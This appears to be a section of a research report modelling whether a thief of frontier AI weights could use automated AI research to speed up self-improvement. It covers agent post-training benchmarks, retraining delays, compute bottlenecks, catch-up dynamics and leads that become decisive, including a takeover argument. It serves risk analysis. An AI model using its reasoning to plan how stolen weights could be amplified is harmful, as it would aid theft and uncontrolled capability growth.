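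### Agents that train other models

The clearest recent evidence comes from *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which gives an AI agent ten hours and one chip to raise a raw language model's score on one target benchmark. The agent can search the web, collect data and choose any training method, but it may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. An AI judge looks for cheating, and if the agent breaks the rules, the run gets the raw model's score.

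The full test combines four small models with seven benchmarks, covering maths, science, programming, tool use, creative writing and health advice. The overall score gives more weight to benchmarks where the companies' own training produced smaller gains. The human baseline is 51.1, the score of the official versions the companies released.

| Model or agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Raw models | 7.5 |
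| Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025 | 9.9 |
| Raw models given a few worked examples | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March 2026 | 23.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, August 2026 | 34.1 |
| Claude Fable 5, August 2026 | 41.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 with Locus, August 2026 | 44.7 |
| Official versions | 51.1 |

The test has had more than one version, so small score differences mean little. In March, the best agent did only slightly better than raw models given a few examples in the prompt. By August, Opus 5 with Locus had closed most of the gap to the models' official versions, and Clark expected an agent to pass 51.1 before the end of 2026.

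Locus added more than ten points to Opus 5's score, enough for it to beat Fable 5 running without Locus. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), a different scaffold raised the Chinese model GLM-5.2 from 31.7 to 39.0, above the 36.2 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored with a standard scaffold. A thief could therefore make the same weights noticeably better at research, but would first have to build or find such a scaffold. A poor scaffold can also greatly lower a good model's score. In the March tests, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20 with OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7 with an open-source one.

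With more compute, agents have already matched the human baseline. Locus used more than 4,000 hours of chip time to reach 51.6, beating the official version of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents eight chips each and had them train a single model for six kinds of task. The agents raised its score from 15.9 to 67.3 in 104 hours, for about $12,000, compared with 66.5 for the official version. On tests the agents didn't know about, their model scored 48.2 and the official version scored 47.9.

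The agents in the Athanor experiment mostly combined known methods. All four settled on the same public collection of reasoning examples within the first hour. The alternatives they tried later did worse, and progress flattened out. The agents were good at catching badly formatted data but rarely checked whether the answers in it were correct. They couldn't use a stronger AI for help, but stronger models had produced much of the public data they used. A thief trying to improve a leading model would have no data from stronger models to draw on.

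Choosing what to try seems harder for agents than carrying it out. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) covers 1,338 runs, in which agents reliably completed the training process and improved on the raw model. The paper concludes that execution is not the main constraint and that improving it would add little. *TrainExplorer* attributes the problem to agents' habit of refining their first strategy without trying others. Its scaffold gives agents a library of more than 300 research papers and changes one part of the training process at a time. With the scaffold, agents' rate of switching strategies rose from 9.5% to 37.5%.

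Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reports that early evidence from Epoch AI's InnovationEval points to "no".

Developers can also fine-tune a model's weights to make it better at training models. In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 350 records of training experiments that had substantially improved a model. They fine-tuned GLM-5.3 on these records, and its PostTrainBench score on six tasks rose from 36.6 to 45.6. The score rose to 48.2 when they had GLM-5.3 grade the individual decisions in the records and left out about a quarter of the text to avoid teaching bad ones. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate many more practice tasks of this kind.

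This is close to the loop a thief would want, because fine-tuning made the model better at fine-tuning. But GLM-5.3 used its new skill on small raw models that people already knew how to improve. Improving a finished model at its own level, and then doing it again, would be much harder.

### When the gains run out

This example is original, and its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the thief's first round of improvements triples its effective research labour, so that its AI researchers do the work of three times as many copies of the original model. The tripling can come from better researchers, more of them, or both. The improved researchers then look for further improvements, but each round's gain is only 60% of the previous round's on a logarithmic scale.

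The second round therefore yields 0.6 of a tripling, a factor of 3^0.6, or about 1.9. The third yields 0.36 of a tripling, a factor of about 1.5. The series 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … adds up to 2.5 triplings, so the total approaches a limit of 3^2.5, or about 15.6 times the original labour.

Most of the increase in labour comes early. The thief has 8.6 times its starting labour after three rounds and 15.3 times after ten. Faster rounds don't raise the limit, which is 15.6 times the starting labour. If the thief halves the length of every round, it reaches that limit in half the time.

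This is more pessimistic than the growth equation with *r* below 1, where progress slows but never quite stops. Here progress stops because one set of weights has room for only 2.5 triplings, and each round uses up 40% of what remains.

A round might also create new room for improvement. For example, a better scaffold might let the model attempt harder problems, and further training on those problems might improve it further. The next table shows what happens if each round replaces some of the room it uses up.

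| Share of the used room that each round replaces | Each gain compared with the last | Labour after three rounds | Labour after ten rounds | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 8.6 times | 15.3 times | 15.6 times |
| Half | 80% | 15 times | 135 times | 243 times |
| Three quarters | 90% | 20 times | 1,300 times | 59,000 times |
| All | 100% | 27 times | 59,000 times | None |

Gains shrink from round to round unless each round makes new improvements possible as fast as it uses up old ones. If it does so faster, each round's gain is larger than the last.

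We can't tell from the experiments so far which row is closest, because they either cover a single round of improvement or use small models with a long way to catch up. Watching a thief for a few rounds might not settle the question either, because after three rounds a thief whose gains will never run out has only about three times as much labour as one that has nearly reached its limit.

Even the smallest total, 15.6 times the labour, would make research about five times as fast if λ is 0.6 and there is enough compute for experiments. But this is a level effect, and the victim can make the same kinds of improvement to its own copy.

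### Whether a model can create its own next lesson

Reinforcement learning is the best candidate for meeting this condition, because a model that learns from its own attempts can surpass the examples it has seen. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself, so every improvement also gave it a stronger opponent. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, notes that AlphaZero needed only four hours of training to do this.

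A research model could do something similar by writing its own problems, attempting them and training on the attempts that work. This is possible when checking an answer is easier than finding it, as it often is in programming and maths.

Checking a model's solutions before training another model on them can make a large difference. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, a small model learned to solve programming puzzles from a larger model's solutions. Its score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% when nobody checked the solutions, and to 38.2% when a computer ran them and kept only the correct ones. Much of AI research is harder to check, and it can take months to find out whether a promising research direction works.

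The stolen model's own abilities may limit how far it can be improved. Reinforcement learning strengthens what sometimes works, so the model learns very little from problems it never solves. Larger models also often gain more from the same technique, as Davidson and colleagues found with step-by-step reasoning and tool use. A thief that only adjusts the stolen weights can't make the model larger, so some later techniques may never work well on it.

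Good practice problems can also be hard to produce. Transformer quotes Peter McIntyre, head of Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for several leading AI companies. He says the need for human expertise heavily limits his company's work and that building environments too fast would "just produce slop". Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, argues that much of what AI researchers know exists only in their heads or depends on studies nobody has done yet, so recording it would take months or years. A thief that has to stay hidden would have more trouble hiring such experts than the victim would.

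Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that data will slow progress down, but expects progress to accelerate anyway. It describes two difficulties:

- **The human-quality ceiling.** Developers now improve their data largely by drawing on what people already know, for example by paying experts to record their work. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to create better examples from scratch. It can do this by thinking about each one for longer, or by building problems whose answers are easy to check.
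- **The paradigm tax.** Models understand today's methods well because people have written millions of explanations and programs about them. When AI invents a new method, no such library exists. A few write-ups wouldn't be enough, because models need far more examples than people do, so AI would have to write a whole library itself.

Forethought argues that neither difficulty changes whether each step takes less time than the one before. Suppose successive improvements would have taken 12, 9 and 7 months, and the lack of human data makes each take 50% longer. They would then take 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months, so progress is slower but still speeds up. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

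The argument works if the handicap is about the same at every step, but it may grow for a thief that only adjusts its copy. Once the easy gains from the existing weights are gone, further improvements may need a larger model or a different design. In the example, such a thief would replace a shrinking share of the room for improvement it uses up.

Forethought also assumes that developers can change how models learn. One of its main answers to the paradigm tax is a training method that needs far fewer examples, which AI researchers could discover during the explosion. A thief could immediately train its existing copy on better practice problems. To benefit from a better method for the main training run, or from a new model design, it would have to train a successor.

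## Training a successor to the stolen model

To train a successor, the thief has to start again from random weights. The training run takes months, and the chips it uses can't run AI researchers at the same time. The thief also needs chips before the run to test which new methods work.

Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much long training runs would hold back an intelligence explosion. The existing work is mostly theoretical.

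### How much retraining slows the loop

Tom Davidson's rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), starts from the number of times software must double before the pace of progress doubles. Without retraining, Davidson's best guess is about five, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten. With λ at 0.6, five doublings correspond to an *r* of 1.5.

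Retraining raises the number of efficiency doublings needed to double the pace of progress from five to six. The first five make research twice as fast, but the whole cycle is twice as fast only if training also takes half as long. The developer can halve the training time by using a sixth doubling to shorten the run instead of improving the model. Progress still accelerates, but each speed-up takes about 20% longer to arrive. Retraining slows the fastest explosions the most, because one that needed only a single doubling to double its pace now needs two.

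This result assumes that a developer can always turn better efficiency into a shorter run. It also treats research and training as separate steps, although in practice a developer would keep doing research while a model trains.

Davidson also simulated an explosion, in which the delay was much longer. The simulation starts on the day AI fully automates AI research, when algorithms are doubling in efficiency about every month, roughly ten times the pace of early 2025. It measures how long the equations take to reach infinity, a stand-in for whatever limit would end the explosion in practice.

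| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

A 100-day first run makes the explosion take about three times as long, and a 30-day run about twice as long.

The theory and the simulation differ because they assume different things about what happens before full automation. In the theory, AI takes over research gradually and the developer shortens its training runs as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short by the time progress is ten times as fast. In the simulation, progress is ten times as fast on the first day, but training still takes as long as before. Davidson concludes that retraining matters more if automation arrives suddenly.

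A laboratory that steals the model can switch from human researchers to AI systems within a week, but its training runs still take as long as before. The simulation therefore fits the thief better than the theory does, while the victim, which automated its research step by step, may be closer to the theory. Stealing the victim's know-how would also give the thief the methods that shortened the victim's training runs, but the same runs would still take longer on fewer chips.

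### A thousand-day training run

The calculations in this section are original. Suppose the victim trained the stolen model in 100 days, and the thief has all of the victim's know-how but a tenth of its compute. Repeating the run would take the thief 1,000 days and would only produce another copy of the model it already has. To train even an equal successor in 100 days, the thief must first make training ten times as efficient. That requires 3.3 doublings of software efficiency, which would not make the AI researchers any better.

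A thief with only the weights would be much worse off. If its training methods were two years old and needed eight times as much compute for the same performance, the run would take 8,000 days, or about 22 years.

The thief doesn't have to wait for the full tenfold gain before it starts training the successor. Its methods keep improving, so a later run takes less time, but waiting another day is worthwhile only if it shortens the run by more than a day. If efficiency improves at a steady rate, the best time to start is when the run would take about 1.4 times as long as efficiency takes to double.

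| Time for training efficiency to double | Best day to start | Length of the run | Equal successor ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | At once | 1,000 days | Day 1,000 |
| 7.6 months (3 times a year) | Day 366 | 332 days | Day 698 |
| 3.6 months (10 times a year) | Day 292 | 159 days | Day 451 |
| 1 month | Day 136 | 43 days | Day 179 |

The first row shows the earlier example of a thief with a tenth of the compute, where *r* is 1 and the victim's software doubles every six months. The middle rows use estimates of recent progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and the last row uses the pace in Davidson's simulation. In each case, a successor with twice the effective training of the stolen model would be ready about one doubling time later.

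The delay could range from six months to nearly three years, depending on how much the stolen model speeds up the thief's research. The middle rows are probably too optimistic for a thief whose research only matches the industry's past pace, because companies reached that pace while their compute was growing quickly.

The thief could shorten the run by stopping everything else. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and to training that never reached a product. If the victim divides its research compute the same way, a thief with a tenth as much could repeat a year of the victim's final runs in one year. But during that year it would have no chips left for experiments or for running the stolen AI researchers.

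The thief could also keep training the stolen weights instead of starting from random numbers, as the developer in Davidson's simulation does. This builds on the compute the victim has already used. But if the thief used half its chips for further training, in 100 days it would add only 5% to the original run's compute, before any efficiency gains. The victim would add 50% in the same time. The thief would also have to keep the stolen model's design.

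A 100-day run on a tenth of the chips is a smaller run, and many past improvements in algorithms helped smaller runs less. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability can never exceed the square of the training compute, however good the algorithms are. In that case, a thief that trained with a tenth of the victim's compute would have a ceiling a hundred times lower.

### How retraining widens the thief's disadvantage

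Without retraining, a thief with a tenth of the victim's compute takes only about four times as long to make the same progress, because extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. But the same training run takes ten times as long on a tenth of the chips.

Suppose a new generation of AI takes the victim nine months of research and three months of training. The thief needs about 36 months for the research and 30 for the training, so its cycle takes 66 months, 5.5 times as long as the victim's. Now suppose automation cuts the research to one month for the victim and four for the thief. The victim's cycle then takes four months and the thief's takes 34, which is 8.5 times as long. As research gets faster, training makes up more of the cycle, and the thief's overall disadvantage grows towards its tenfold disadvantage in training.

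The thief and the victim can both use better software to shorten their training runs, but the ratio between their run times stays the same unless the thief shortens its runs by a larger proportion than the victim does.

### Why the time per generation matters

In the growth equation, every improvement in software immediately adds to the research workforce, so the equation reaches infinity at a finite date when *r* is above 1. Ord shows that this result depends on the generation time, which is how long each turn of the feedback loop takes.

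If every turn takes at least a month, the loop can turn at most 12 times in a year. Each turn raises capability by a finite amount, so capability at the end of the year is finite too, however large the gains. Capability can approach a vertical asymptote, a date by which it grows without limit, only if the turns shorten towards zero fast enough that their total length stays finite. If the first turn takes 100 days and each later turn takes half as long as the one before, an infinite number of turns fit into 200 days. If the turns instead take 100 days divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, they also shorten towards zero, but their total length grows without limit and there is no asymptote.

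Bigger gains per turn can't make up for this. If capability squares every three months, going from 2 to 4 to 16 to 256, it grows faster than any exponential but is still finite at every date. Ord argues that this kind of growth, faster than exponential but without an asymptote, is the normal result once a model of the loop includes its generation time.

Ord's *r* is a different quantity from the returns to research. For example, when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the returns are 1.5 and Ord's *r* is 1.2.

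*The Singularity Has a Distribution* applies the same idea to the growth equation by adding a fixed delay between an improvement in software and the moment the improved software joins the workforce. Any delay removes the asymptote, whatever the value of *r*. If *r* is above 1, growth is still faster than exponential. In the long run, the number of times software has doubled grows by a factor of *r* in every delay period.

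With a delay of three months and an *r* of 1.386, the number of software doublings itself doubles about every 6.4 months, so software that had doubled 10 times would have doubled about 20 times roughly half a year later. If the thief's delay is ten times as long because it has a tenth of the chips, going from 10 doublings to 20 takes more than five years.

Adding researchers doesn't remove the delay. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds a similar limit in its own model, in which extra research effort makes gains build up faster only until the length of the development cycle becomes the constraint. After that, only a shorter cycle speeds up progress. Training time is therefore a serious problem for a thief with plenty of stolen labour, because adding more labour won't help.

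### When runs can't get any shorter

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. Some improvement cycles are very short, such as an AI rewriting its own scaffold in seconds, but these change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research and would soon stop producing gains. Designing a better main training run takes months, and a new generation of chipmaking equipment can take decades.

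If the generation time has a floor and each turn improves AI by a constant percentage, an explosion would go through three phases:

1. Growth accelerates as AI takes over research and each turn gets shorter.
2. Turns reach their minimum length, and growth settles into a very fast exponential.
3. Software approaches its limits and growth levels off.

When *r* is above 1, a head start therefore becomes worth more and more during the first phase, but stays worth the same multiple during the second, as it does when *r* is 1. The theft's growth effect would then become a level effect, provided the thief would eventually have reached the second phase without the theft.

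A minimum training time can also stop the thief from falling further behind. In this example, made up for this report, each new model halves the time needed to train the next one, down to a minimum of 30 days, perhaps because developers need that long to test a model. The victim's first run takes 100 days and the thief's takes 1,000. The example ignores research time.

The victim reaches the floor with its third run and the thief with its seventh. The thief is 900 days behind when it finishes its first successor and about 1,700 days behind when it reaches the floor. From then on, both produce a new model every 30 days, so the lag stays constant. If the floor comes from a shortage of chips instead, the thief's minimum run is longer than the victim's and the lag keeps growing.

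Outsiders would find it hard to tell which kind of growth was under way. Ord gives the example of a growth rate that rises from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%. If the rate kept rising by the same amount each month, capability would always stay finite, even though these early figures look like the start of an explosion towards an asymptote. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times.

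### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A thief must find ways to improve the stolen model before it can train a better successor. Copies of the model can propose thousands of changes, but the thief needs chips to test the promising ones. If more thinking can make up for fewer tests, a thief with few chips can still make rapid progress. Otherwise, most of the copies will be waiting for test results.

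Economists measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 2 means that if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies use about 2% more compute per researcher. Above 1, each input can largely replace the other. Below 1, a shortage of one limits what the other can do, and at 0 the two are useful only in fixed proportions.

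In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimate the elasticity by checking whether AI companies used more compute per employee when compute became cheaper relative to wages. They used 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages, compute prices and training compute at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

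The table shows their two estimates, one for all research compute and one for experiments at the scale of each company's largest models, along with several checks.

| Data | All research compute | Experiments at the largest scale |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

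A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, so the second column amounts to an estimate of zero.

The two methods give different results because compute became much cheaper while the largest models became much bigger. The price of research compute fell sharply when counted in chips, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as they would if it could replace people. But the price of a large experiment rose faster than wages, because each one needed so many more chips. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

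Which method is right matters a great deal for whether the loop can accelerate:

- If the elasticity is above 1, the usual condition applies, and *r* must be above 1.
- If it is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by the weight of labour in research must be above 1. With equal weights for labour and experiments, *r* must be above 2.
- If it is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any AI.

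The data can't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Their results would be the same for any constant fraction, but not if the fraction changed over time. Assuming a constant fraction also meant assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and the results in the second column are especially sensitive to this assumption.

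The results in the first column are also less certain than they appear. Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as giving similar results, but the 0.89 in the last row is below 1, where an explosion becomes implausible. Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues likewise call the evidence on compute mixed.

### Many stolen researchers and few chips

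The next table, which is original to this report, shows the thief's research effort at different elasticities, as a multiple of its effort before the theft. The thief had 1,000 human researchers and now runs 200,000 AI researchers, with the same compute for experiments as before. Labour and experiments had equal weight before the theft.

| Elasticity | After the theft | With twice the AI researchers | With twice the experiment compute |
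|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| 2.58 | 69 | 134 | 71 |

The theft makes the thief's research staff 200 times as large. At an elasticity of 2.58, this multiplies its research effort by 69, which would make its progress about 13 times as fast if λ is 0.6. Extra experiment compute would hardly help in that case. At an elasticity of 0.5, the larger staff only doubles the research effort, and progress is about 1.5 times as fast. At an elasticity of zero, the stolen researchers add nothing, because 1,000 people could already keep every available chip busy.

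A value of zero is too extreme to take literally, because it implies that choosing better experiments is worth nothing, and choosing well is much of what a good researcher does. But even at 0.5, the stolen model couldn't start a self-reinforcing loop. Better software would give the thief more researchers, but they would be waiting for the same few experiments, so the theft would have only a level effect.

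A thief in this position could run fewer copies of the stolen model and use the freed chips for experiments. The copies that chose which experiments to run would be the most valuable. The victim would face the same limit with ten times as many chips, so its rate of progress would also stop rising, but at a higher level.

The number of near-full-scale experiments a thief can run also depends on the size of the model it wants to train. Whitfill and Wu measure experiments against each company's own largest training run. A thief with a tenth of the victim's compute could run as many near-full-scale experiments as the victim if its largest models used a tenth as much training compute. But to beat the stolen model, which was trained at the victim's scale, the thief must either train at that scale with a tenth as many near-full-scale experiments to guide it, or find methods efficient enough to do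 it with a much smaller run.

Small experiments can partly solve this problem if their results predict the results of large ones. Whitfill and Wu give the example of a developer that can predict reliably from experiments a thousandth the size of a full run, and so can run a thousand times as many. By the same reasoning, a thief that learned to rely on experiments a tenth as large would make up for a tenfold shortage of experiment compute, but its final training run would still take longer.

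A single improvement in predicting experimental results doesn't change whether the loop can accelerate, because it raises the number of useful experiments only once while the workforce keeps growing. The predictions would have to keep getting better. Chan and colleagues note that developers can already predict some results from very small experiments and could plausibly get better at it with more research, but it is unclear whether that would be enough.

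## Following a frontier that keeps moving

So far we have assumed that the thief learns nothing from the victim after the theft. Real followers keep learning by reading the leader's papers, hiring its staff, using its products and copying whatever works, and a thief could do the same.

Being behind can even help. In the 1950s, the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that countries that industrialised late could grow faster than Britain had, because they could adopt machinery and methods others had already developed. Economists call this the advantage of backwardness.

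### The catch-up equation

In 1966, the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps put a similar idea into an equation in which a follower improves faster the further behind it is. With the follower's own research added, it can describe a thief:

g_thief = g_own + φ (V − T)/T

- V and T are the software levels of the victim and the thief.
- g_thief is the growth rate of the thief's software.
- g_own is the part of that growth that comes from the thief's own research.
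- φ (phi) measures how quickly the thief can turn the victim's advances into improvements of its own.

The fraction (V − T)/T is the thief's proportional distance from the victim. If the victim's software is twice as good as the thief's, the distance is 1, and with φ at 1, copying adds 1 to the thief's growth rate. The rates are continuous and yearly, so a rate of 1 multiplies software quality by about 2.7 in a year, and a rate of 2.3 by about 10.

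If G is the capability gap, V/T, the proportional distance is G − 1. The gap stays constant when the thief and the victim grow at the same rate:

g_victim = g_own + φ (G − 1)

Solving for G gives the steady gap:

G = 1 + (g_victim − g_own)/φ

If the gap is larger than this, the thief has more to copy and grows faster than the victim until the gap shrinks back. A smaller gap leaves less to copy, so the thief grows more slowly than the victim and the gap widens. The thief's lag is ln(G)/g_victim, the time the victim needed to cover the gap.

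The worked figures here and below are this report's own. They set φ and g_own at 1 and speed up the victim tenfold.

| Victim's growth rate | Victim's software doubles every | Steady gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 3.6 months | 2.3 times | 4.3 months |
| 23 | 11 days | 23 times | 1.6 months |

The faster victim is only 1.6 months ahead, but each week of that lead represents ten times as much progress. In the second row, the thief's growth comes almost entirely from copying, which contributes 22 to its growth rate, while its own research contributes 1.

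### What a theft adds for a follower

Suppose the thief in the first row steals a complete copy of the victim's system. The gap closes at once, but the thief then has nothing left to copy. It advances only as fast as its own research allows, and the gap opens again.

| Time since the theft | Victim's software compared with the thief's | Thief's software compared with no theft |
|---|---|---|
| At the theft | Equal | 2.3 times better |
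| 6 months | 1.6 times better | 1.4 times better |
| 1 year | 2.0 times better | 1.13 times better |
| 2 years | 2.3 times better | 1.01 times better |

This is weaker than a level effect, because the gain disappears. The thief would have picked up the same advances within a couple of years by following the victim. A follower that relied on theft to stay close to the frontier would have to steal again every few months.

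The theft has a lasting effect if it also speeds up the thief's own research. If the stolen model raises g_own from 1 to 2, the steady gap falls from 2.3 to 1.3, leaving the thief about 1.8 times better off permanently. This is still a level effect, because in the long run the thief grows at the victim's rate with or without the theft. The exception is when the thief's own research becomes faster than the victim's, in which case the thief overtakes the victim and no longer has anyone to follow.

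For a thief with little compute, continuing to learn from the victim can matter more than the theft itself. In the earlier example, a thief with a complete copy and a tenth of the victim's compute fell eighteen months behind in two years. If that thief keeps learning, its lag levels off at about five months when φ is 1 and the victim grows at 2.3.

### Automated researchers as copyists

Nelson and Phelps thought φ depended on education, since better-educated farmers take up new methods sooner. A stolen research model could also raise φ. Its copies can read every new paper on the day it appears, write the code, and test whether a published or leaked result holds up. Secrecy lowers φ because it leaves the copies with less to read.

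| φ | Gap, victim at 2.3 | Lag | Gap, victim at 23 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 times | 13.8 months | 221 times | 2.8 months |
| 1 | 2.3 times | 4.3 months | 23 times | 1.6 months |
| 10 | 1.1 times | 0.6 months | 3.2 times | 0.6 months |

If automation speeds up the victim's research, the thief's research and the thief's copying tenfold, the gap stays at 2.3 and the lag falls from 4.3 months to 13 days. The gap therefore grows only if copying speeds up less than the frontier does.

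The weakest assumption in the equation is that copying becomes more powerful without limit as the gap widens. A thief whose software is 23 times worse may be unable to use the victim's latest method, because the method builds on a dozen earlier ones the thief never learned or helps only in a training run too large for the thief to carry out.

A more cautious version replaces (V − T)/T with (V − T)/V, which can never exceed 1. Copying then adds at most φ to the thief's growth rate. With φ and g_own at 1, the thief can't grow faster than 2. If the victim grows at 2.3, the thief's lag eventually increases by about 1.6 months a year. If the victim speeds up to 23, the lag increases by about 11 months a year, close to the 12 months a year it would increase if the thief made no progress at all.

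I put more weight on the cautious version when the gap is large. Automated researchers remove the limits on reading and programming, but the thief still has to train a model using what it learns.

### Whether faster progress shortens a lead

In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, argued that a company with a lead of a few months to three years could become powerful enough to take over the world, even if AI progress was gradual. Kokotajlo had changed sides by 2021, when *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explained that the argument had wrongly treated a lead measured in ideas and a lead measured in time as the same thing.

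Suppose a leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year. The lead is three years. If the rival starts gaining 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months, and the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

How a project's lead changes depends on where the ideas come from. In Kokotajlo's toy model, a project progresses in proportion to the number of ideas it can use. If every project keeps its ideas secret, the lead in ideas grows while the lead in time stays constant, as with two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. If the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and the other 90% are public, its lead in ideas grows a little, but its lead in time shrinks a lot.

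Ord's warning that self-improvement would widen a leader's advantage is about capability, while Kokotajlo's claim is about time. Both are right in the catch-up equation, because a faster victim means a wider capability gap and a shorter time lag. They do differ on how much progress is shared, and very little is shared when an intelligence explosion happens inside one company.

A reader of Kokotajlo's review argued that leaks, staff moves and espionage depend on people, so they may not speed up when research does. A company that can keep each secret for six months would then have many more secrets at any one time. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would be enough.

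Another argument is that self-improvement helps followers directly. Suppose one company's model trains a better one, which then trains a third that is better still. A rival that gets access to the third model can use it to train a fourth without having paid to develop the first two, as the leader did.

The leader can keep its best model for its own research and sell a weaker or more specialised one, or limit how much work outsiders can buy. A theft gets around these restrictions, but only once. The follower still has to train the fourth model, and meanwhile the victim may have built a fifth that nobody outside has seen.

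### Diminishing returns to compute

A follower with little compute could also catch up because extra compute matters less and less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold every year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (1.4 times a year) and better algorithms (2.8 times a year). The comparison uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

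loss = 1070 C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is effective training compute. The loss can't fall below 1.7 however large C gets, so the leader eventually runs out of room to improve while the small developer keeps improving.

With these numbers, the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. By my calculation, it falls to about 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty, even though the leader is by then using about a hundred billion times as much compute. With an older estimate of how loss depends on compute, the peak comes after about ten years.

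A thief could rely on this result only in part. It assumes that the small developer gets every improvement in algorithms as soon as the leader does, so it doesn't account for the leader keeping improvements secret. The result is also about loss, which measures how well a model imitates existing text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, where a model can learn things no person has written down. Automated AI research would probably depend on both.

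Their evidence from real models is mixed. Models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have come much closer to the best models on a test of general knowledge. But when they used parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing.

### When a lead feeds on itself

Better software is only one way to stay ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models two economies competing over advanced AI to determine when an early lead becomes permanent. The model tracks three gaps between leader and follower: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Together with ordinary capital, these determine the gap in income per person.

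Setting hardware aside, two equations describe the core of the model (the letters here differ from Sytsma's):

change in technology gap = s × technology gap + l × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = q × technology gap − m × deployment gap

The gaps are logarithms, so a gap of zero means parity. The technology gap closes through imitation and leaks if s is negative, and widens if s is positive because better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh them. The other terms describe learning from use (l), wider use of better AI (q), and the follower's tendency to catch up in deployment (m).

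A lead compounds whenever s is positive. It can also compound when s is negative, if l × q is larger than −s × m. In one of Sytsma's examples, l and q are both 0.9, and the technology and deployment gaps each tend to close at 0.2 a year. The lead grows without any self-improving AI because l × q is 0.81, much more than the 0.04 for −s × m. In another example, l is 0.05, q is 0.1 and both gaps close at 0.25 a year, so the follower catches up.

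Hardware adds a third route. A shortage of chips limits how widely the leader can use its AI, which at first helps the follower. But if the leader spends its extra income on more chips, the shortage eventually protects its lead.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn from wide ranges. The leader began with a temporary head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly.

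| | Result |
|---|---|
| Follower eventually catches up | 20–24% of simulations, depending on the setting |
| Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years | 39–62%, depending on the setting |
| Share of those 100-fold gaps with self-reinforcing technology (s above 0) | 96% |
| 100-fold gaps driven by reinvestment in hardware | 80 simulations |
| 100-fold gaps driven by learning from use | 2 simulations |

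A longer head start had little effect on whether the lead compounded, but it made a 100-fold gap within twenty years more likely. With fast-moving capital, the share of cases that reached this gap rose from 46% for a three-month head start to 62% for a two-year one. With self-reinforcing technology, the gap took about ten years on average to reach 100-fold. In a newsletter post also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median of about 14.5 years for the slower routes.

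These percentages are not probabilities, and Sytsma doesn't present them as forecasts. The simulations draw s evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five in eight start with self-reinforcing technology, and all of those must diverge. The upper limit is a rough guess based on Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automation would speed up software. It assumes that half of software progress matters and that a quarter of the resulting advantage stays with the leader.

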